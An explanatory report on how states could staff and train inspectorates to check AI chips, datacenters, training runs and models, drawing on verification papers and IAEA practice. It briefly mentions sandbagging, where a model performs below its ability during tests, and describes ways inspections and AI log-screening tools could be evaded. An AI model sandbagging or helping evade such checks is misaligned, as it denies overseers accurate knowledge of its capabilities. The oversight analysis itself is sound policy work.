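# Building state technical expertise for inspecting AI developers and datacenters

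## What inspecting AI developers and datacenters involves

Inspecting AI developers and datacenters means checking, for a state or an international body, what AI models companies are building, how much computing power they use and what equipment their buildings contain. The subject is new, but some rules already depend on these facts. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips. But Ansari (2026) compared the arrangements in the EU, the US and the UK in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that all three rely on computing figures that companies report themselves.

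An inspector is a person with the authority to check such figures, and an inspectorate is the organisation that employs, trains and sends out inspectors. The knowledge an inspector needs depends on which part of the process they are checking, so it helps to start with how companies make these models.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) starts by buying or renting thousands of AI chips, which are specialised processors such as datacenter GPUs. The chips sit in racks in a datacenter, a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them and network cables that let them work on one problem together. Their processing power is called compute and is measured either in chips or in operations performed. Training also requires data, the text and other media from which the model learns, and algorithms, the code that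 turns the data into a model. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study of how states could check on one another, Harack, Trager and colleagues identify compute as the easiest of the three to govern because it is physical.

Then comes the training run. For weeks or months the chips work through the data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Shorter rounds of training, known as fine-tuning, shape its behaviour. Staff test the result for dangerous abilities and for how well its safeguards hold, managers decide whether to release it, and customers begin to use it, which takes yet more chips. (The boundaries are blurry. Newer models do more of their computing while they answer, so the chips that serve customers may matter more to a regulator than they used to.)

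At every stage, a state might want to know whether developers and datacenter owners are complying with the rules and telling the truth. It might ask whether chips reached the buyer who declared them and are still there, and whether a datacenter is as large as its owner says. For a training run, it might ask whether the run stayed under a legal limit on operations and whether it used any forbidden data. It might also ask whether the company carried out the safety tests it promised, and whether customers use the same model that the testers saw.

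Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checking that a company's declared computing is what it claims from checking that no undeclared computing exists. The second is much harder. Harack and colleagues note that it helps that the supply of AI chips is finite, because the more chips inspectors can account for, the fewer anyone could be hiding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes large datacenters as easy to recognise from their server racks and cooling equipment, though it also raises the possibility of sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter in case someone has secretly converted one into a datacenter.

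The checking itself divides into three jobs that need rather different people: facility inspection, the auditing of training runs, and model evaluation.

### Facility inspection, with an invented example

A facility inspection is a visit to a site to confirm what equipment is there and how it is used. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list what inspectors can check in a declared datacenter, including the chips' identifiers, the site's total computing power and any signs of tampering. Inspectors would also trace the network links, since the wiring determines how many chips can work together on one model. Between visits, seals and cameras can monitor the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear material, already uses numbered seals that reveal whether someone has opened a container. *Mechanisms to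 Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, and share control of the doors used to move equipment in and out. Most of this work calls for server technicians and network engineers who can spot forged paperwork.

Suppose a company, Calder Compute, declares a datacenter with 20,000 AI chips to its national inspectorate. The company, numbers and outcome are invented, but the main steps follow the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald (2026) drew up in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls.

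Calder's compliance officer files the declaration. It contains the export licence, a statement of what the chips are for, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the employees who will show the inspectors round. An analyst at the inspectorate compares the declaration with records the state already holds. This desk work limits what inspectors can prove on site, because they can confirm that the right chips are present only if there is a record of which chips should be there.

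The analyst then draws 300 serial numbers at random and keeps them from Calder until the team is in the building. The analyst draws 300 because, if one chip in a hundred were missing or fake, a sample of that size would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (the chance of picking only genuine chips is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%). If only 20 of the 20,000 chips were missing or fake, the sample would miss all of them about three times out of four.

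On the day of the inspection, the lead inspector checks the guides' identity papers against the names on file to catch impostors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

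So Calder's visitors check more than the labels. A hardware inspector finds each of the 300 chips, looks for moved stickers and makes sure the machine runs. If a number looks doubtful, she can verify the powered-on chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key, which takes longer but is harder to fake. A network inspector follows the cables and compares them with the declared layout. A technician examines the seals and cameras from the previous visit. Another colleague photographs the sampled equipment, recording the time and place, and takes screenshots of the matching inventory entries.

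Two of the 300 serial numbers don't match. That alone isn't alarming, because broken chips get replaced. Staff at one US supercomputing center physically replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 high-end GPUs a year, and at that rate Calder would replace about 90 chips a year. The site manager produces a repair ticket for one of the two chips, but nobody can find any paperwork for the other.

The lead inspector writes the report, listing the serial numbers checked, both discrepancies and Calder's explanation for one of them, and recommending that the company account for the other within 30 days. Officials at headquarters review it and decide whether to open an investigation. They conclude in writing that the sampled inventory agrees with the declaration, apart from one unexplained chip. The team has learned almost nothing about what the 20,000 chips computed over the past month, because the same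 hardware can train a frontier model or run a weather simulation.

### Auditing a training run

An audit checks a developer's records, systems and practices against a stated rule or claim. The evidence for a training run is mostly digital. Job logs record which program ran on which chips and for how long, and code repositories hold the programs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the minimum records a developer should keep: the sources and licences of the data, the filtering applied to it, a training configuration detailed enough to repeat the run, the evaluations that justified release, and the approvals and exceptions that managers granted.

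Auditors can use compute accounts to check a developer's records against its hardware. Calder's 20,000 chips, running around the clock for 30 days, supply 14.4 million chip-hours. If the logs account for 11 million of those, and repairs and idle time for another million, then 2.4 million are missing. That is equivalent to more than 3,300 chips running all month, and an auditor would want to know what they were used for.

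The arithmetic is easy, but trustworthy inputs are hard to get. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as usable today. These records cover chip-hours, power draw and network use, but each company's records include only its own customers and leave out machines that a developer owns. Meters built into the chips would be better evidence but still need research. Wasil and colleagues say developers could also evade inspection by doctoring logs, hiding code or moving the work to an organisation that has never registered as an AI developer.

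Much of an inspection therefore depends on interviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a demanding kind. The auditors choose one piece of work and study its code, training setup, experimental results and development history without telling the people responsible, then question those people in a meeting. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to generate answers, and the auditors must conduct the meeting from their own understanding. The auditors therefore need to have trained models themselves, or to have worked closely enough with people who do to notice when an answer makes no sense. Even then, interviews are uncertain evidence because, as Baker and colleagues point out, their value depends on how well any accomplices can lie.

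### Evaluating the model

Model evaluation means testing what a finished or nearly finished model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators give it tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as writing working code for a cyberattack. They also try to bypass its safeguards with prompts, which is called red-teaming. Ideally, they also test a version with the safeguards removed to see how much harm the model could do if they failed. Much of this work requires no travel because evaluators can run the simpler tests over a remote connection.

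The hard part of inspecting AI is judging whether a capability is dangerous. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) contrasts this with chemical weapons inspection. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is conclusive, whereas a cluster of GPUs can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. To judge capabilities, an evaluation team needs machine-learning engineers and specialists in fields like biology and computer security. It also has to consider sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during a test.

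### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit by an independent organisation can support. The levels differ in how much the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also exposes the model's internals, and gray-box access falls somewhere between the two. The costs below are the paper's loose estimates, and the last column gives the paper's assessment as of January 2026.

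| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees and does | Who audits | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model; runs private tests, reads selected documents, interviews key staff | One organisation or a small team | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access, samples of training logs, compute records; repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff across departments | Accredited organisations, with subcontractors for areas such as security and biosafety | Early to mid-2026 |
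| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; monitors continuously, may examine any system or decision | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout; tests hardware samples to destruction, visits sites unannounced | Independent teams, probably with government involvement and security clearances | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

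At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements and would miss any deliberate concealment. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered first-hand, which is enough to expose sloppiness or cherry-picked test results, but still assumes that the company is not lying. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. Only AAL-4 is meant to detect well-resourced attempts to cheat, and it is the level Brundage and colleagues envisage for an agreement between the United States and China.

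"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It calls the two upper levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", and its 2027 dates assumed that large investments would begin soon. Auditors need a wider range of skills as the levels rise. AAL-1 is mostly model evaluation, AAL-2 adds a good part of a training-run audit, and by AAL-4 the auditors need people who can take apart hardware in a datacenter.

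### What an inspector learns along the way

Harack and colleagues think companies and states are mostly wrong to worry that facility inspectors will carry off secrets. A person walking through a datacenter using only human senses can perceive the building's layout, the hardware and how it is connected, which is what the inspector came to check. The models and data are electrical states inside the chips, which nobody can see by looking at a rack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at far more sensitive sites, their missile facilities, under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The argument holds only if states keep military equipment and other secrets out of the inspected buildings. Armed forces may also object to revealing where their chips are.

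Inspectors who read code and logs could learn valuable secrets, since a training method can be very valuable and its central idea may be short enough to remember. Harack and colleagues observe that a person's memory, unlike a computer's, can't be wiped after a check. They would therefore leave most of the reading to software in a jointly monitored datacenter on neutral ground, and use people chiefly as a stop-gap or when the software flags a problem. These human assessors would see only agreed portions of the material and report each judgment only as compliant or not. Afterwards they might be barred for some years from working for any state or leading AI company. Harack and colleagues also consider having assessors live in isolation for years, but regard this as unworkable in most cases. Such restrictions would probably deter many good engineers from applying.

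*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes a "whole-lab inspection" that would give American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to the messages, work logs, code and compute records of each other's AI companies, and the right to question staff. Choussat and Khoja accept that this would open the companies to auditors from a rival country, but argue that the secrets are already leaking through staff turnover, espionage and hacking. That may be right about today's security. But a company that expects to tighten its defences would give up secrecy it might otherwise have kept, and stealing secrets piecemeal is surely harder than reading them with permission.

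Brundage and colleagues suggest milder precautions for audits within one country: monitored laptops, work on company premises and non-disclosure agreements. Firms already take similar precautions when a potential buyer examines their books.

### Where the people can come from

A state can hire such people already trained, train them itself, borrow them, or license outsiders to do the work.

Pay is an obstacle to hiring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier AI. The gap should matter least for facility inspection, which a good datacenter technician can do, and most for auditing and evaluation, where the state competes with AI companies for the same people.

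Training widens the pool of potential inspectors, because the state can start with engineers, accountants or police investigators and teach them the rest. But training takes time and becomes outdated. The same authors estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need continual revision.

A state can borrow experts through secondments, in which a university, company or another agency lends staff temporarily, or through tours of duty, in which people spend a few years in government before returning to industry. Some treaties do something similar by delegating inspections to an existing organisation's inspectors. The problem with borrowing from industry is that inspectors may soon work for the companies they inspect.

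Licensing private auditors means the state doesn't have to employ the experts itself. Avellar and Grunewald favour it for chip exports because the Bureau of Industry and Security has so few resources, although no accreditation scheme for such auditors existed when they wrote. Licensing also creates the same conflicts of interest as financial auditing, and they are sharper here because many of the people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and would let recent employees take part only as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. Other fields treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that specialises in auditing frontier developers could find it hard to stay under that limit because there are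 so few of them.

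## How many inspectors would be needed, and how soon

The number of inspectors needed depends mainly on how many chips they must check. Harack and colleagues estimate that the world has millions of AI chips and expect that to grow to tens of millions. No inspectorate could examine all of them often, but a sample may be enough. Calder's inspectors drew conclusions about 20,000 chips from a sample of 300, and the same reasoning works for a country or the whole world.

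### Checking a sample

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applied that reasoning to forbidden training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) A large run occupies thousands of chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them to detect the run.

Suppose a fraction f of all chips takes part in a forbidden run, and inspectors pick s chips at random. As in Calder's case, the chance of missing every guilty chip is (1 − f)ˢ, so the chance of catching at least one is

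1 − (1 − f)ˢ

If a run uses a small fraction f of all chips, a 90% chance of detecting it takes about 2.3/f checks, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6/f. The total number of chips affects these numbers only by changing f. Finding a run that uses one chip in a thousand therefore takes about as many checks in a stock of one million chips as in a stock of a hundred million.

### What the chips would have to record

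Calder's inspectors couldn't tell what the chips had computed because a chip keeps no reliable trace of its past work, so Shavit's scheme has to create one.

The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would occasionally take a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and save a hash of it, a short string calculated from the weights that identifies them without revealing them. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with enough detail about the data, code and intermediate weights to show how the model was produced. When inspectors selected a chip, they would read its hashes and ask the developer for the matching transcript. They could then repeat parts of the training on a computing cluster that both sides trust and check whether they got the same weights. A developer that couldn't account for a hash, or whose transcript showed a run over the legal limit, would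 have to explain this to the inspectors.

The formula also has to account for snapshot frequency, because inspectors can't detect a chip's role in a prohibited run if it took no snapshot during that run. If chips took snapshots at random times, once every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips used in a 30-day run would hold some evidence of it. If they averaged one every hundred days, only 26% would, and inspectors would need nearly four times as many checks.

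The scheme also assumes that the state knows about every large stock of chips, that owners can't alter the records, and that nobody can predict which chips the inspectors will choose. Repeating a training run is also a problem, because the same computation can give slightly different results each time. Shavit left it to later research to design a secure and efficient way to check transcripts.

No chip on the market keeps such a record. Harack and colleagues call the snapshot features speculative, and in April 2026 Ansari still rated proof-of-training methods as needing research. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters that tally operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another 4 years for enough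 chips to have it. On that estimate, a programme that began now would have metering on enough chips between 2032 and 2034. Until then, inspectors can use sampling only to check that declared chips are where they should be.

### A worked estimate

Every number in this example is an illustrative assumption. There are 10 million AI chips in 500 datacenters, an average of 20,000 each. A forbidden run is using 10,000 of the chips, so f is 0.001. (If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly an H100's rate, the 10,000 chips reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days.) The chips keep trustworthy records. The inspectorate wants a 90% chance of catching the run in each monthly round of checks. An inspector checks 20 chips a day and spends 150 days a year in the field and the rest on reports, training and leave.

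To have a 90% chance of finding at least one violation when one chip in 1,000 is in violation, inspectors need to check 2,302 randomly chosen chips (ln 0.1 / ln 0.999, rounded up). Twelve rounds a year come to 27,624 checks. One inspector can do 3,000 a year, so the inspectorate needs 10 inspectors. Checking every chip once a year would take 3,334 inspectors.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

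| Assumption changed | Checks per round | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,302 | 10 |
| 100,000 misused chips | 230 | 1 |
| 1,000 misused chips | 23,025 | 93 |
| 99% chance of detection | 4,603 | 19 |
| Weekly rounds | 2,302 | 40 |
| 5 checks per inspector per day | 2,302 | 37 |
| Inspectors miss half the guilty chips they check | 4,605 | 19 |

The number of inspectors needed depends most on the size of the forbidden run they are looking for. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% only doubles the work, while looking for a run one-tenth the size multiplies it by ten. Faster chips also add work because the same run needs fewer of them. If chips became five times faster, the run would need only 2,000 chips, and the inspectorate would need 47 people to find it among 10 million chips.

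A cheater could also use fewer chips for longer, say 1,000 chips for 300 days. Each monthly round would have only about a 21% chance of finding the run. The chance of finding it over ten rounds would be the same 90%, but the run may be almost finished by the time inspectors find it.

Shavit estimates in a footnote that about 232 inspectors would be needed, each checking 1,000 chips a year. At that pace, the example above would need 28 inspectors instead of 10. The rest of the difference arises because Shavit's inspectors would make 232,000 checks a year, more than eight times as many as in the example. With monthly rounds, that would give a 90% chance of catching a run that used about one chip in 8,400.

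### Travel changes the answer

Ten inspectors could not check the sampled chips in person unless the datacenters were next door to each other. A random sample of 2,302 chips contains four or five from the average datacenter, so the inspectors would have to visit nearly all 500 sites every month, or about four sites each per field day. Ten inspectors would be enough only if they could collect the evidence remotely, for instance if chips sent their hashes to a server that the inspectors trust.

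Checking more chips at each site may not make up for visiting fewer sites, because the formula assumes that inspectors pick each chip independently, and a cheater may well keep all 10,000 offending chips in one building. At 20 chips a visit, 116 visits would cover the monthly sample, but inspectors would then have a 116 in 500 chance, or 23%, of visiting that building. To raise the chance to 90%, they would have to visit 450 sites a month.

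For in-person visits, then, it's more realistic to count sites than chips. Suppose a team of four spends three days at each of the 500 sites every quarter. That takes 24,000 inspector-days a year, or 160 inspectors, not counting the analysts, managers and lawyers at headquarters or the people who evaluate models. The number of inspectors rises in proportion to the number of sites, team size and visit length.

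The number of sites could grow quickly. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the individual weights) on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far from the frontier, but Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume, for planning purposes, that large models can be trained this way with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small datacenters as well as large ones. If the same 10 million chips sat in 5,000 buildings, the quarterly visits would take 1,600 inspectors. Shorter visits to the smaller buildings would reduce that number, though inspectors would still have to travel to each one.

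### Can inspection scale?

Harack and colleagues think a reasonable number of inspectors would be enough, and cite Shavit for the calculations. They accept that nobody could fully inspect millions of chips repeatedly. They have three narrower jobs in mind: checking all the hardware in a datacenter at the outset, rechecking small parts of it after repairs or when the other side raises a suspicion, and making random visits for anything inspectors can only check on site.

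Ansari is less hopeful. The taxonomy rates physical inspection as usable today but describes it as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The lack of continuous monitoring is the stronger objection. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so a permanent observer at each of the 500 sites would mean hiring 2,500, and they still couldn't see what the chips were computing.

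On the narrower question of what equipment a building contains, Harack and colleagues seem to be right, except perhaps about the initial check. Checking all 10 million chips in one year would take 3,334 inspectors at 20 chips a day each, or 417 if they could treat an eight-chip server as a single item and still check 20 items a day. The work would then fall sharply, because Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to return only occasionally after the first check. An inspectorate would therefore need several hundred people for a year or two and far fewer afterwards, which would make it hard to offer most of them a career. Borrowing technicians or spreading the first check over several years would suit this pattern better than permanent hiring.

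How soon inspectors could start work depends on what they have to prove. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race for more powerful AI, says in its *Summary* of its verification work that states could start in-person inspections almost immediately with current technology. That estimate considers equipment but not the time needed to negotiate access and find staff. Harack and colleagues estimate that full-scale verification of AI rules would need at least a year of serious preparation, and perhaps a few years. They think engineers could build monitoring devices that sit outside the chips, for example in the network equipment, in as little as several months. States would then have to install these devices and convince one another that the devices contain no hidden functions.

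### Starting with a company's own records

Choussat and Khoja argue that governments could begin whole-lab inspections without waiting for any of this technology, because AI companies already record so much of their work. They say most companies even record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors would need little more than permission to read the existing systems, which would show them roughly what a company's head of information security sees.

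Their best idea is for inspectors to start with the jobs that use the most computing power. A developer can't easily reduce the computing power a training run uses, even if it gives the run an innocent name. If a company runs 100,000 jobs in a month, inspectors can sort them by chip-hours and question staff about the largest hundred. A few experienced inspectors could manage this at a cooperative company without new hardware.

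Choussat and Khoja give neither a headcount nor a timetable for reading everything else. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees who each produce 50 messages or documents a day. At 30 seconds apiece, reading one day's output would take 1,250 hours, or a full day's work for 156 people. Ten such companies would require about 1,560 people. Human inspectors could read a sample instead, but a conspiracy might come up in only a handful of messages, which a sample would probably miss.

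The readers would also need more expertise than the proposal suggests. Someone enforcing a ban on AI systems that do AI research has to read an experiment and decide whether the ban covers it, and even the people who ran the experiment may disagree about that. Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads for more than two decades, but those inspectors only had to recognise and count a known object.

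A company that meant to cheat would use separate machines and accounts, so the work would never appear in the logs. Choussat and Khoja would look for such projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power that companies declare, backed up by satellite images and electricity data. This should work for very large projects, but ordinary errors in the accounts may be big enough to hide smaller ones. For example, at Calder's replacement rate, the owners of 10 million chips would replace 45,000 of them a year, and 10,000 chips used for a forbidden run could go unnoticed among the replacement records.

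The case for starting quickly is good where a government has legal power over the companies and mainly wants to catch carelessness or open rule-breaking. It is weaker between rival states, because inspectors have to assume that someone has planned how to evade them.

### Sensors and AI tools

Remote monitoring can cut the number of visits. Besides the cameras that inspectors leave behind, Harack and colleagues would install acoustic detectors, accelerometers and other sensors that reveal tampering. If this monitoring let the teams in the worked example visit once a year instead of once a quarter, the inspectorate would need 40 inspectors instead of 160, plus some to respond to alarms.

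Location checks could save inspectors more trips. A server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years, which is about what ten international inspectors earn in a year. But MIRI explains that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and use another machine to answer in its place, so inspectors would still have to open some racks.

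Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether a job is AI training. According to Ansari, classifiers have reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only where nobody was trying to fool them. Even then, if datacenters ran 100,000 large jobs a month and the software wrongly flagged 5% of them, clearing the 5,000 false alarms at two hours each would take about 75 full-time analysts. The software would reduce travel, but this desk work would offset some of the labour saved.

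AI systems that read logs may do the most to reduce the number of inspectors needed. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could direct such systems to search a company's data and pass on possible violations. In the example of 150,000 messages and documents a day, if the AI passed on 300, four people could spend five minutes on each, whereas reading everything would take 156 people. Without such help, whole-lab inspection looks unaffordable.

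But those four people would depend on the AI for everything they didn't read. Choussat and Khoja mention the option of using the company's own AI agents, but that would leave the company in control of the search for its own violations. Their alternative, an outside AI that the inspectors trust, is better, though it could still overlook things, and an employee could write messages to mislead it. For verification tools in general, Harack and colleagues propose that both sides be able to examine the hardware and code, while the inspectors keep some tests secret so that nobody can prepare for them.

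Inspectors can also test the AI directly by planting invented violations in the logs and counting how many it finds, or by rereading a random sample of the items it cleared. Shavit's arithmetic applies again to this sample. If one cleared item in a thousand contains a violation, rereading 2,302 of them gives a 90% chance of finding at least one, and takes about 19 hours at 30 seconds each. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss a single incriminating message among a million. A second AI from a different developer could search the same logs, and people could look into the cases where the two disagree.

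All of these checks need inspectors who understand both how companies train AI systems and how those systems fail. The tools would replace many of the people who count chips and read messages, but they would reduce the need for the hardest-to-hire experts much less, and might increase it.

### Trial inspections

Almost every estimate here rests on a guess about how much one inspector can do in a day. A trial would replace the guess with a measurement, and Belfield (2024) proposes one in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The inspectors would visit only the largest clusters of chips and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Belfield suggests limiting the inspections in this way partly to protect trade secrets. Belfield also proposes random audits of a register of advanced chips, at sites from the factories to the datacenters.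 Six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) could supply the reports needed to start the register.

Belfield places the trial last of five steps towards an international AI agency, after governments have tested frontier models, linked their AI institutes, agreed common standards and begun remote monitoring. That order reflects how strongly states and companies tend to resist inspectors. Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control agreements during the Cold War, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for more than a decade before states settled its model inspection agreement. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

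An international agency may have to take that long, but a government could run a domestic trial much sooner. Under the same assumptions, quarterly visits to the ten largest datacenters would take 480 inspector-days a year, which one team of four could handle. The team could time each check, record how often serial numbers fail to match for innocent reasons, and find out which tasks a datacenter technician can do without a machine-learning engineer.

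## How the International Atomic Energy Agency trains its inspectors

An inspectorate that grows beyond a trial team has to recruit and train people every year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the obvious model for a standing AI inspectorate because it has sent inspectors to nuclear sites for decades. The IAEA needs roughly two and a half to three and a half years to go from advertising a job to having a fully capable inspector, even though its applicants are already experienced nuclear specialists.

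### What nuclear inspectors check

Nuclear safeguards are the IAEA's checks that countries are not using civilian nuclear material for weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept these checks on all their nuclear material. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the routine. Each country declares its material, and inspectors count the containers of uranium or plutonium, weigh and measure some of the contents, and compare the results with the plant's records. They also install seals and cameras. Calder's inspectors did much the same job with chips.

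This routine can miss material that a country never declared. After the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Getting inspectors this wider access took decades, far longer than the months needed to train them. The agency's board approved the text in 1997, but eight years later GAO found that 120 of the treaty's 189 members still hadn't brought it into force. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

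Governments can also withdraw access. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002. In 2025 the agency could not verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) blames this on Iran's persistent lack of cooperation. More inspectors would not have helped in either case.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. The table compares its recent workload with earlier figures from the IAEA Bulletin (2001) and two later agency articles.

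| Period | Inspectors | Sites | Inspections a year | Initial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 213 | about 900 | nearly 2,500 | 10 weeks |
| About 2010 | 250 | over 900 | over 2,000 | 3 months |
| 2016 | about 385 | about 1,300 | – | 5 to 6 months |
| 2024 to 2026 | – | over 1,300 | over 3,000 | 6 months |

The columns are only roughly comparable. The last figure for inspections includes other kinds of field checks, and the later figures for sites include small locations outside nuclear plants. The inspector counts may also cover different groups of people, because growing from 250 to 385 in about six years would have taken more than 20 additional inspectors a year. The agency hires about that many in total, so almost nobody could have left.

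### Getting the job

The agency advertised its 2026 training places in April 2025. Applicants needed a degree in physics, chemistry, engineering, information analysis or international relations, with a specialisation relevant to nuclear technology. The IAEA's notice, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), also required at least five years of relevant experience, preferably in the nuclear field, and the ability to write analytical reports in English. A medical examination is compulsory because inspectors may work near radioactive material. The job comes with a 36-month contract and a post in Vienna, Tokyo or Toronto.

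In 2016 the IAEA said it received around 250 applications a year and hired 15 to 25 people.

Successful applicants usually know a good deal about nuclear plants already. In 2000 nearly half of the inspectors had a background in nuclear physics, nuclear engineering or a related field, and almost a quarter came from chemistry, chemical engineering or metallurgical engineering. Only 7% came from disciplines such as accounting, economics and business. An IAEA article from about 2010 describes a class of 13 recruits. One was a physicist from Mexico's nuclear safety commission, another had worked for British Nuclear Fuels, and a third had spent 20 years at Indonesia's atomic energy agency, where he was a senior safety engineer.

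### From the classroom to a reactor

Even people like these need a long course, because few have inspected anything for an international body. The IAEA Bulletin explains that the introductory course is meant to bring recruits with different backgrounds to a common level. They study the stages nuclear fuel passes through, from uranium processing to spent fuel, and the legal agreements that determine what an inspector may demand to see. They also learn to audit nuclear material accounts, apply seals, service cameras and use instruments that measure a sample without destroying it.

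Trainee inspectors then take written and oral exams. In one multiple-choice question, the 2010 class had to identify the correct statements about the Additional Protocol. An inspector who misunderstands this agreement could demand access the agency has no right to, or accept a refusal that the agreement doesn't allow.

After the exams, the recruits practise at a working nuclear power plant. They audit the plant's records, verify fresh and spent fuel, and check seals and cameras, documenting everything as they would in a real inspection. A plant's spent fuel pool may hold thousands of fuel assemblies. Inspectors check them with a viewing device that picks up the blue glow the assemblies give off under water.

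New inspectors normally work under a more experienced colleague on their first real inspections, and they have a mentor throughout their first year. The mentoring seems to have improved. A former inspector told GAO for its 2005 report that the agency had no good system for providing mentors. The former inspector also said that recruits with weak English struggled to absorb the training, which was all in English.

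Within a year or two, inspectors return for courses on more complicated plants and on measuring instruments. In 2001 one of these courses was linked to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. After Iraq, the agency added further courses, including one on taking swipe samples that can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work, and a four-day workshop on combining all the evidence about a country into one evaluation. In an observation course, inspectors practise noticing and remembering the layout of a building or the look of its equipment, and working out what it means if something doesn't fit the country's declaration. That course could also help datacenter inspectors, who might be shown a hall of replica servers.

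IAEA officials told GAO in 2005 that new inspectors usually take one to two years to become fully comfortable and capable in the job. For someone who answered the 2025 advertisement, the whole sequence looks like this:

- April to June 2025: applications open and close.
- March to August 2026: training course.
- From September 2026: supervised inspections, then independent work, with a mentor for the first year.
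- Between late 2027 and late 2028: fully capable, if the one to two years start when the course ends.

The course accounts for only six months of this. Nearly nine months passed between the closing date for applications and the first day of class, so a government in a hurry could save as much time by hiring faster as by cutting the course. The degree and five years of work experience come first and are harder to speed up.

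### Where experienced recruits come from

The IAEA's inspectors included 69 nationalities in 2000, but most were from industrialised countries, partly because, according to the IAEA Bulletin, inspectors tend to come from countries with large nuclear industries. An international AI inspectorate would probably find it even harder to recruit widely, because so few countries have companies that train frontier models. It could find datacenter technicians almost anywhere, but it might have to draw many of its auditors from the United States and China, which would also be the countries that most wanted to know who was inspecting them.

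The agency tries to increase the supply of inspectors with a ten-month traineeship, which it has run since 1983 for young graduates and junior professionals. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards training*, the traineeship is aimed particularly at people from countries with little or no nuclear industry. Trainees attend workshops, work with mentors and practise at nuclear facilities. Some may later join the IAEA, and others may join their own country's safeguards authority. The traineeship is a slow way to produce inspectors, because a young graduate will still need several years of work to qualify for the job advertised in 2025. But it also gives countries people who can keep proper nuclear accounts, which makes an inspector's work easier.

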